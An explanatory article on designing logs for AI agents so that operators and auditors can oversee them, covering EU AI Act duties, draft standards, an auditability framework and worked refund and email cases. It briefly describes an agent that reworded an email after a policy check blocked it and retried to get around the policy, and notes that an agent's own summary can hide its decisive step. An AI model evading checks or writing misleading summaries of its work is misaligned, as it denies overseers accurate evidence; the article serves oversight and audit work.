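# One log for the auditors and operators of AI agents

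## What does an AI agent's log record, and who reads it?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside it, for example by querying a database, sending an email or making a payment. A language model decides which tool to call next, but it produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, reads that text and carries out the calls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) places tool access, permissions, memory, policy checks and handoffs to people in the harness. The harness usually writes the log as well. The log is an ordered collection of entries about the agent's runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. Each entry records one event.

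Companies use agents so that nobody has to approve every step, so any checking has to rely on the records the harness keeps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes typical logs as covering every model call, tool call, memory access and decision branch. People use these entries for debugging, compliance audits and incident analysis. Software also uses them. For instance, a harness can mark a skill for revision after it fails several times.

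### One refund, entry by entry

Consider a constructed example, a retailer whose agent handles refunds. A customer writes that an €84 kettle arrived cracked. The agent may pay refunds of up to €50 alone. Above that sum an operator, a person who watches running agents and can intervene, has to approve. The run takes 50 actions, including searches of the refund policy and a check of the customer's photograph. Eight of its entries look like this:

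| Time | Event | Entry | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request | Run R-0412 opens for customer C-118 | The customer's message and photograph |
| 10:02:14 | Model output | Model name, token counts, request for an order look-up | The full text that the model returned |
| 10:02:14 | Tool call | `look_up_order`, order 5512 | The complete arguments |
| 10:02:15 | Tool result | Success after 0.6 seconds | The order, with the customer's address |
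| 10:02:40 | Tool call | `issue_refund`, order 5512, €84; the harness holds the call because the sum exceeds €50 | The complete arguments, with the model's stated reason |
| 10:04:50 | Approval | Operator A accepts the held call | The text on the operator's screen |
| 10:05:20 | Error | `issue_refund`, attempt 1, no answer within 30 seconds | The error message |
| 10:05:23 | Retry | `issue_refund`, attempt 2, success, payment P-7730 | The payment service's full reply |

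Real harnesses produce a similar sequence. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists separate events for the user's prompt, the model's response, each permission decision, each tool result and each failed request to the model. The event for a failed request includes the number of attempts. One identifier links all the events that follow from a prompt, and another links a permission decision to the result of the same tool call. A call that the harness rejects leaves a decision entry but no result entry, so someone who reads only the results will miss the blocked calls.

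One field in the decision entry gives the source of the decision, which can be a person at a prompt, a script the company has added, or "config". "Config" covers company policy, personal settings, an automatic classifier and several other routes, without distinguishing between them. A separate field gives the classifier's verdict if there was one. Someone reading the entry later may be able to tell that no person made the decision, but not which rule determined it.

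Entries can also mislead when read alone. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, counts each tool call, approval decision, delegation and external side effect as an action, but treats the sequence as the unit of harm. In the constructed refund, the error at 10:05:20 means only that the harness received no answer. The payment service may still have sent the refund, in which case the retry paid the customer twice. Shi and DiFranzo observe that retries help an agent finish its task, but that repeating the task after a refund has gone out may deepen the problem.

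### Entries, payloads, views and summaries

The right-hand column of the table contains payloads, the full content attached to an entry. Payloads make up much of a log's bulk and contain most of its private data, so engineers tend to handle them separately. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, has draft conventions for AI systems that follow this split. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier, and makes arguments and results opt-in. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the entry, so that different people can have access to each. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model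 and the tokens used. These fields would let an auditor establish, without opening any customer's message, which version of the agent handled a refund.

What an agent's log records depends heavily on its default settings, and two companies can truthfully say they log everything their agents do but mean very different things. Claude Code redacts the text of prompts and the details of tool calls unless an administrator switches them on. Even then, it cuts any single argument longer than 512 characters and limits the whole set to about 4,000. Administrators can have it save complete model requests and responses to files and log only the file's location, though it still removes the model's extended thinking (the intermediate reasoning before an answer). A refund agent with the same defaults would record that a tool ran and succeeded, but not the refund amount or the order number. *The 2026 Singapore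 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much fuller logging: inputs, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions.

Most people see a view of the log on their screen, not the entries or payloads themselves. A view is a selection or arrangement of entries that software computes for one kind of reader, such as a list of all refunds awaiting approval. A summary replaces the entries with new text or a number. Anthropic's own tools separate log events, which describe each prompt, request and tool result, from metrics, which count tokens, costs, sessions and tool decisions. A reader can't trace a count of 300 accepted tool calls back to a particular run, such as R-0412.

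Readers can trace each line of a view back to the log if the line carries the identifier of the entry behind it. Shi and DiFranzo favour this arrangement, with different views for different roles, all tied to the same action identifier and source. They also point out that a concise summary of a long run can hide the step at which the decisive action took place, and that the system that acted may also have written the summary.

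### The two readers

Shi and DiFranzo list operators, auditors, developers, users and affected third parties as audiences for such evidence. An auditor is a person outside the operating team who checks afterwards whether claims about the agents are true. Operators and auditors may need the same entries, but they read them under conditions that differ in almost every respect, and the difference grows with the volume of entries.

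The constructed retailer completes 2,000 refund runs a day. Counting one entry for each action, which is a simplification, and an average of 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or 6 KB for an entry with its payload, its log grows as follows:

| Constructed example | Runs | Entries | Tokens | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 50 | 75,000 | 300 KB |
| One day | 2,000 | 100,000 | 150 million | 600 MB |
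| Audit period of 180 days | 360,000 | 18 million | 27 billion | 108 GB |

Two operators watch the agent. If each works an eight-hour shift, they have 57,600 seconds between them, or about 29 seconds for each run and just over half a second for each entry. An auditor has weeks, but 30 eight-hour days spread over the period's 360,000 runs come to only 2.4 seconds per run. An auditor therefore has time to study a particular refund closely, but not to read the whole log.

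| | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What needs action now? | Did a stated claim hold over the period? |
| When | During the run or minutes later | Weeks or months later |
| Time available | About 29 seconds a run in the constructed example | Hours for a selected refund, seconds for an average one |
| Prior knowledge | Today's rules, the tools, which service has been slow this morning | The claim and the written policy, but little of daily practice |
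| Trust in the party that wrote the log | Usually high: the operator works for the same company and can check the payment system directly | Not something to assume: the company under audit also controls the harness |

According to Shi and DiFranzo, operators need the log to show current risk signals and the status of cases passed to a person. Auditors need it to show the origin of the evidence, the policy versions in force, the permissions and the decisions taken.

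The last row of the table has the widest consequences. An operator who acts on a wrong entry tends to find out quickly, because the customer complains or the payment system shows a different sum. An auditor may have little evidence besides the log, which is supplied by a party with an interest in the audit's result. More detail does not solve this problem, because a company could alter or omit a detailed entry as easily as a brief one.

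### Where their needs collide

Suppose the constructed retailer claims that, over the 180 days, no refund above €50 went out before a person had approved it. To test the claim on run R-0412, an auditor needs to know which version of the refund rule was in force that morning, who the approver was, what sum and order were in the held call, and what text was on the approver's screen. The auditor also needs the sequence of events, because an approval that arrived between the two payment attempts would have come too late for the first. The auditor then has to decide whether one approval covered one payment or two. These facts are spread across the run's entries and payloads, and a step that seems unimportant, such as a search that returned last year's policy, may explain the outcome.

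*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An agent queries customer records and sends an email, and the log contains both actions. It does not record that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. Without these steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the policy.

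An operator who received all of this at 10:05 would be worse off, with half a minute to read it. Run R-0412 used 75,000 tokens, which is more than 55,000 words at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. A single line is more useful: "R-0412: €84 refund approved, paid on second attempt, check for double payment." The operator then knows to check for a double payment, the one thing that may still be reversible.

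The same line is almost useless to the auditor. It would look identical if a faulty rule had marked the refund as approved without any person seeing it, and it comes from the company whose claim is being checked. A somewhat longer line would not help much either. The operator's needs are fairly stable, so a designer can decide in advance which signals to show. But the claim an auditor has to check is often not known until the runs have ended, and the next one may concern refunds to a particular country or the use of customers' photographs. So the log has to contain details whose relevance nobody could have predicted when the harness wrote them.

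### Auditing, monitoring and observability

These needs correspond to different activities, although vendors and engineers often use the terms loosely. Observability is how well people can work out what is happening inside a system from its output. Monitoring means that a person or a program continuously watches that output for signs of trouble. Nian and colleagues define auditing as reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility on the basis of trustworthy evidence. They argue that observability lets an operator know that something happened, while auditability, which they break down into five conditions, concerns whether the evidence is sufficient to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible.

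In the constructed refund example, monitoring starts from a signal, the timeout followed by a second attempt, and ends once an operator has confirmed that only one payment left the account. An auditor starts from a claim and can find that it failed even if no alarm was raised. Audits are still needed when bad actions are stopped as they happen because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a blocked action still needs an explanation, and a human override needs evidence of where it came from.

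Existing tools reflect this division. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse give developers detailed traces for debugging, typically within a single application. Company-wide audit logs gather events from many systems, but they treat each event separately and have no built-in way to represent who delegated authority to whom. In the constructed refund example, such a log might show an €84 payment under the agent's credentials without linking it to the operator who approved it.

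Shi and DiFranzo found a comparable imbalance in 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, 17 clearly described the limits of the agent's authority, and only 6 made clear where a check could stop a consequential action in time. A single coder produced these counts from a deliberately selected sample, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. The counts are evidence of what developers choose to describe, but only indirect evidence of what deployed logs contain.

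The activities can still use the same entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations deploying agents protect their logs against tampering and run monitoring and alerts on the audit data. This suggests that an entry written for auditors or operators may also be useful to the other group, though it doesn't settle whether they should share one log.

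## What do laws and standards require the log to record and keep?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, already expects one log to serve several readers. Its central rule on logs is Article 12, which applies to AI systems in the Act's high-risk category. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

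- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name) follows how it performs in use
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses it

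A company that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer under the definitions that artificialintelligenceact.eu shows alongside *Article 12*.

Monitoring by the deployer is close to what operators do, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists urgent duties that come with it. A deployer with reason to think that the system may present a risk has to suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, it has to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A company that first opens its log months later will struggle to meet these duties. Post-market monitoring, by contrast, often means comparing weeks of runs or successive versions of a system. The same log therefore has to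 support both quick and slow reading, though Article 12 does not require both readers to use the same display.

External auditors have a role in enforcement, although they are not among the three purposes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, appoint independent auditors. The Office can also order companies to explain their systems and to keep any data it needs to assess compliance. These powers cover only the systems that the Office supervises, mainly those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and those within very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request information through these authorities, in accessible language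 and a machine-readable format. A raw log would meet the format requirement more easily than the language requirement.

### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

Most of the high-risk category is defined by what a system is used for. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists fields covered by Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A separate group covers AI systems embedded in products already subject to EU safety legislation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples closer to everyday agents, including systems that score credit applications, filter CVs, price insurance or triage emergency calls. The article's statement to developers that their agent is "probably high-risk" is true only of agents that work in one of the listed fields.

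The example retailer's refund agent probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, so Article 12 would not apply to it. Article 12 could apply if the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay for a kettle in instalments, because the agent would then be assessing credit. Providers can claim an exemption for a system that does not materially influence decisions, but according to Help Net Security, this is hard to argue for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

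The logging duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, so whether an existing agent has to comply may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change. The regulation also added "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code affects which bodies may assess such systems, but it creates no separate logging duty for agents.

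### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 states the purposes of logging but lets the provider choose almost all the fields. *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Help Net Security adds that the Act doesn't prescribe a format either.

The exception is remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by their faces. Logs of these systems must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For the constructed refund, run R-0412, the equivalent entries would be the start and end times, the order database, order 5512 and Operator A. They would show an auditor who took part, but not how much the agent paid or that it attempted the payment twice, so even the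 most specific list in Article 12 would not be enough to check a claim about refunds.

Read literally, the phrase "technically allow" also covers a system that can log fully but whose default settings leave a particular company's log with little in it. Two other articles narrow this gap. *Article 13*, on the European Commission's page, requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can properly collect, store and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. A provider can therefore oblige deployers to use a fuller logging setting by writing it into the instructions. The instructions could also tell an auditor what an ambiguous value means, such as "config" as the source of a permission decision.

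Article 12 also doesn't mention tamper-evidence. On its wording alone, a company could keep its log in an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit. A writer in Help Net Security argues that logs have no evidentiary value if someone could have altered them without detection and the company can't show otherwise. He has an interest in the matter, since he is developing a tool that signs agents' log entries. He is right about the gap, but his claim is too strong, because an auditor can still compare a doubtful log with the retailer's bank statements.

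### Standards still in draft

European standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The candidate for logging is the draft standard prEN 18229-1. According to a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. It contains requirements on how to implement logging, what the instructions for use should contain, and how to use risk management to choose which events to log. It also treats events for post-market monitoring and events for the deployer's monitoring as separate topics, which suggests that the drafters expect the two kinds of monitoring to need partly different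 entries. If each company chooses events based on its own risk assessment, two companies could keep rather different logs and both conform to the standard.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 specifically covers logging for AI systems. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that neither standard was finished. In July the European Union gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying several parts of the Act, including Articles 12, 13 and 26, and publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. Companies that design their logs before then have to work from the three purposes and a list of topics.

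### Two internet drafts

Engineers have begun to propose more precise formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with twelve mandatory fields. The table applies them to the moment when the harness held the €84 refund in the constructed example.

| What the reader learns | Mandatory fields | Constructed refund, 10:02:40 |
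|---|---|---|
| Which entry this is, and its place in the sequence | `record_id`, `session_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | An entry in run R-0412, linked to the entry before it |
| When the event happened, and whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action | `timestamp`, `record_phase` | 10:02:40, before execution |
| Which agent acted, and how well others can verify its identity | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `trust_level` | The refund agent, its version, and a level from L0 (no verification) to L4 |
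| What happened | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` | A decision, with the outcome "escalated" |

Sharif added the `record_phase` field in the August version of the draft because an entry written after an action cannot prove that any check took place beforehand. The draft now requires the software to log, before execution, any decision to deny or escalate an action. For high-risk systems, it also requires a prior entry for every action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database or a customer's inbox. This would help an auditor check the retailer's claim that a person approved each large refund in advance. But the software that writes the log also fills in this field, so it could label a late entry as an early one, in breach of the format. Sharif recommends timestamps from an outside authority for agents at the higher trust levels.

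Some facts that the auditor of R-0412 needs are optional or absent. The language model's name and the reason for a denial are both optional. The March version, which sets out the details for each type of action, requires an entry for a tool call to contain the tool's name and a hash of the parameters, a short fingerprint computed from them. Sharif chose the hash to keep personal data out of the log, but it means that nobody can read the sum of €84 unless the company has stored the payload elsewhere. None of the seven action types is specifically for a person's approval, so Operator A's decision would probably go into an optional field for human interventions. That field has no place for the text on the operator's screen.

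*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) covers how an agent proves its identity and gets permission to act. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, apply existing standards rather than define a new protocol. One of these standards is OAuth 2.0, a widely used method of granting software limited access to an account. Their work is relevant to auditors, who need to know whether the agent named in a log entry was the one that acted, and on whose authority. Sharif's format also depends on knowing this, but takes its trust levels from a separate scheme called MCPS.

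An IETF working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced in September 2026. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, not that it has approved the contents. Sharif's draft is an individual submission that no working group has adopted, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless he renews it. Sharif also claims that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the article contains no such requirement. A company could adopt his format because it is useful, but doing so would not establish compliance with the Act.

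### The original and the reduced version

An older American catalogue of security controls is clearer about how one log can serve different readers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, or SP 800-53. US federal agencies apply it to their systems, and many companies use it by choice. It was not written with AI agents in mind, but three of its audit controls fit them well:

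- **AU-6** requires an organisation to review its audit records at set intervals for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, and to report what it finds.
- **AU-7** requires tools that reduce the records to a form people can analyse, without altering their original content or order in time.
- **AU-9** requires the organisation to protect the records and the logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion.

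Under AU-7, the retailer's operator could read a one-line summary of run R-0412, as long as the 50 entries it summarises stayed unaltered and in order. AU-9 gives less protection against the company itself, because an administrator may be authorised to change the log. NIST's stricter versions of AU-9, for systems where a failure would do the most damage, add storage on a separate system and cryptographic protection.

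NIST leaves each organisation to choose which events to log. The Singapore Consensus is more specific and calls for fuller logging, but it is a research agenda and does not bind any company.

### Six months, and the duty to erase

Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

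Keeping log entries for six months can leave too little time to audit a six-month period. Suppose the constructed retailer deletes each entry after 183 days, and an auditor starts work when the 180-day period closes. The audit takes 30 working days, or six weeks, and by the end the retailer has deleted the entries from the first 39 days, or 3.9 million of the 18 million. Keeping everything for another six weeks would avoid this and add only about 25 GB of storage, but the retailer would also hold customers' messages, addresses and photographs for longer.

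The retailer must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. In many cases people can also demand that a company erase their data. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the six-month minimum does not apply where other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. But the GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation. Because each law makes an exception for the other, neither fully settles what a company should do when a customer asks in the third month for a photograph to be deleted.

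datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on a German data-protection blog, treats the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This is a reasonable reading for the entries themselves. It is less convincing for every payload, because a log can show that an agent examined a photograph without containing the photograph, and Article 12 doesn't require most systems to store such material. A refund agent outside the high-risk category can't rely on the Act's six months at all. Its owner would need another ground for refusing erasure, such as accounting rules or the defence of a legal claim.

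Separating payloads from entries reduces the conflict. Sharif's format lets a company erase the content but keep a fingerprint of it and a marker that holds its place in the sequence. An auditor could use the fingerprint to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but could not recover a deleted sum or image from it. The company therefore still has to decide which payloads its future auditors are likely to need. For high-risk systems, it can do so during the data protection impact assessment, where the GDPR requires one. Article 26 requires the deployer to use the provider's instructions in that assessment, and those instructions include an explanation of the logs.

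The log also contains employees' data. Sharif recommends identifying an operator by a pseudonym or role instead of a name. A role would be too vague for the hypothetical retailer, where two people do the same job and an auditor may need to know which of them approved a refund. A pseudonym would work if the company kept the key linking it to a person for as long as it kept the log entries.

External auditors may be unable to access data even before it is deleted. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow companies, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. Companies must delete the data once they correct the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and no other party may access it. An external auditor who wanted to repeat the bias test on the same data would apparently need a different legal basis.

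## What must the log contain for an auditor to reach a verdict?

The AI Act and its draft standards leave companies to choose most of the fields in a log. Nian and colleagues suggest choosing them by starting from the verdict an auditor has to deliver and working back to the evidence. In their scheme, a verdict on an agent's action has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the log. They call these properties the five dimensions of auditability and give each two metrics.

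| Dimension | The auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity: the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of a run's phases that the log shows. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases |
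| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that the log can settle. Audit detection latency: the time from a violation until the log makes it possible to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
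| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: a four-level scale. Verification cost: the time it takes to check the whole log |

### How a log can fail on one dimension alone

Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a refund: the tool, the order, the sum, the payee and the outcome. A refund agent with sparse default settings might log only the tool and the outcome. Every refund then has an entry, so the action coverage rate is 1, but record fidelity is 0.4. A log that describes half of the refunds in full and omits the rest scores 0.5 for coverage and 1 for fidelity.

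Lifecycle coverage concerns phases such as approvals, retries and handoffs. The constructed run R-0412 has four such phases: gathering evidence, waiting for approval, the first payment attempt and the retry. If the harness logged everything except the approval phase, phase coverage would be 0.75, and the auditor would see the photograph check followed by a payment, with no record of whether anyone approved it. The gap burden would be two steps or 130 seconds, depending on the unit the company has chosen. Both metrics are necessary because a log with 90% phase coverage may lack one step or a thousand. Neither metric can show whether nobody gave an approval or the harness failed to log it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but they consider the problem open.

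A log that contains every action and phase can still fail on policy checkability if it omits a field that a rule depends on. The framework covers only structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as requiring approval before a certain tool runs. The latency metric is useful to operators as well as auditors because it measures up to the point when the log first makes a violation provable, which may be months before an auditor opens the log.

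Responsibility tends to become hard to trace when several agents work together. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but not A's role or how B selected the skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping such audit trails coherent.

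Some of this information may survive outside the log. Nian and colleagues tested a method that plants a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the key can estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The method cannot recover a sum or approval that is missing from the log.

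A log can score perfectly on every other dimension and still fail on evidence integrity, for example if the retailer's administrators can edit it unnoticed. The scale runs from no protection, to logs that only allow additions, to logs with hash-chained entries, to signed logs that an outsider can verify. Nian and colleagues consider integrity the foundation, because an auditor cannot rely on the other four dimensions without it.

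A run must reach a threshold on seven of these ten metrics to count as auditable. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, indicate only how slow or laborious an audit will be. Companies set the thresholds themselves, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on what is good enough. The coverage metrics are also hard to use in practice. The action coverage rate, for example, divides the number of logged actions by the number that took place, and an auditor who has only the log doesn't know the second number.

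The best evidence that a log can meet most of these conditions comes from Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call before the harness executes it. Its signed entries contain the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, and they distinguish blocked, pending and approved calls. Aegis directly supports four of the dimensions but only part of responsibility attribution, because it records the immediate executor but not everyone who delegated the task. Members of the same research group built Aegis and the other tools behind the paper's evidence, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

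### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable from a log if it requires a field that the log preserves for none of the steps in a run that could help to decide it. The proof is that a decision needs every field the rule requires. They concede that the result is not deep, but it means that one omission in the log's design can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the company logs.

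To check the constructed retailer's approval rule for refunds above €50, an auditor needs at least these fields:

- the sum
- the time of the payment
- the time of the approval
- whether a person or a piece of software gave the approval
- an identifier that links the approval to the payment

If the harness records the source of every approval as the ambiguous "config", the fourth field is missing from every relevant entry. The auditor then cannot establish that a person approved any of the refunds, despite having 18 million other entries. If the sum were missing instead, the auditor could not even tell which refunds the rule applied to.

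The proposition applies only if the field is missing from every entry in the log. If the tool-call entry lacks the sum but the payment service's reply contains it, the auditor can use the reply. Some duplication between entries is therefore useful, even though it looks wasteful to an engineer. The converse of the proposition does not hold, because an auditor can have every required field and still be unable to decide whether the rule was followed, for instance when the only approver named in the log approved a different refund.

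"Undecidable" describes the log that the auditor has, and another source may settle the matter. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) gives a procedure for this, designed for privacy rules such as those in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The procedure treats each fact as true, false or unknown, checks whatever the current log can settle, and returns a residual policy of the remaining conditions. Any later, fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one. For R-0412, the residual policy might contain only the condition that the approval came from a person. This is more useful to an auditor than "undecidable" alone, because it specifies what to ask the company for.

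### From one action to a claim

Companies usually make claims about many actions at once. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the framework to such claims, drawing on the conditions under which professional auditors accept an engagement. Zhao also co-wrote the paper by Nian and colleagues, so the two works don't provide independent support for each other. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

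- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and an auditor can tell without opening a log. The auditor and the company have to agree on all four elements in advance. Otherwise the company could narrow its claim after finding a refund that counts against it.

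Zhao's decision rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one authentic action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if each action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured every such action. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

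### The email case, states A to D

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its actual policy, P-7, requires each external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorisation server (the system that decides what software may do). The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent.

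The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that handles all external email.

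| State | Evidence | Deciding field | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but sets no limit on recipients | None, because a configuration contains no sent emails | March claim undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: all three logs agree | Grant g-5531, with the same recipient and attachment hash as the delivery | This email complied |
| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's chat interface, a delivery at the gateway, and no matching grant in a complete server log | The grant, absent from the log that should contain it | This email violated P-7; March claim contradicted |
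| D | Email tx-31: no grant in the agent's entry, and no server log for that hour | The grant and the correlation identifier, absent from every surviving record | This email undecidable |

State A is the evidence a buyer often gets from a sales document. It shows what the agent was able to do, but not what it did in March. In state B, the order of events matters as much as the matching fields. The server logged the person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery a second later. State B settles only one email, so the March claim still needs a match for each of the others.

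Neither tx-23 nor tx-31 has a visible grant, yet the verdicts differ. For tx-23, the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued a grant, so the absence of one from the log is evidence that nobody did. For tx-31, the firm lost that hour of the log while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the gap does not establish a violation. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. The auditor therefore needs to know which periods each log covers as well as what its entries contain.

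The case has a weakness for an external auditor. The firm's identity team exports the server's log, and its IT department exports the gateway's. Both teams may be independent of the people who run the agent, but they work for the firm that made the claim. The retailer in the constructed example is in a better position if an outside payment service keeps its own record of each refund. Zhao has also not tested the method. The proposed test would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

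### Why a confirmation differs from a grant

The agent's interface did log a confirmation for email tx-23, given by somebody using the account of a user named Alvarez. The July version of the IETF draft *AI-Auth* (Kasselman et al., 2026) states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It requires the agent's developers to tie each one to a verifiable grant from the authorisation server. The server can, for example, send a request to the user's phone, so that the approval doesn't pass through the agent's interface. The draft notes that the existing protocol for such requests fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

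The first of two differences between the confirmation and the grant is who writes the record. Zhao imagines two histories with identical records, one in which a person approved the action and one in which nobody did. If only the audited party logs approvals, the evidence can't distinguish the two histories, so no reliable decision rule can return "supported". Operator A's approval in run R-0412 has this problem because the harness logged it. The retailer's own log could contradict its claim about large refunds, but could not support the claim without other evidence.

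The other difference is that a grant under P-7 names the recipient and the exact file, while a click on "accept" shows only that somebody agreed to something. If the agent swapped the attachment after the approval, the hash would no longer match. European payment law has a similar rule for electronic payments. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains that the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee that the payer agreed to. The same article, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires payment providers to make the payer aware of both. The rule probably doesn't apply to a retailer's internal approvals, but it shows that tying approvals to exact details is practical in a system with very many transactions.

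The retailer could issue a grant for "one payment of €84 to customer C-118 for order 5512". Under that grant, the second payment would have no approval if the payment service carried out both of R-0412's attempts.

Software can produce further evidence related to a grant. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed, describes a signed record of a person's approval of one exact action. The draft stresses that "a receipt is evidence, not authorization". The server may check the receipt and link it to a grant, but the server still decides whether to authorize the action.

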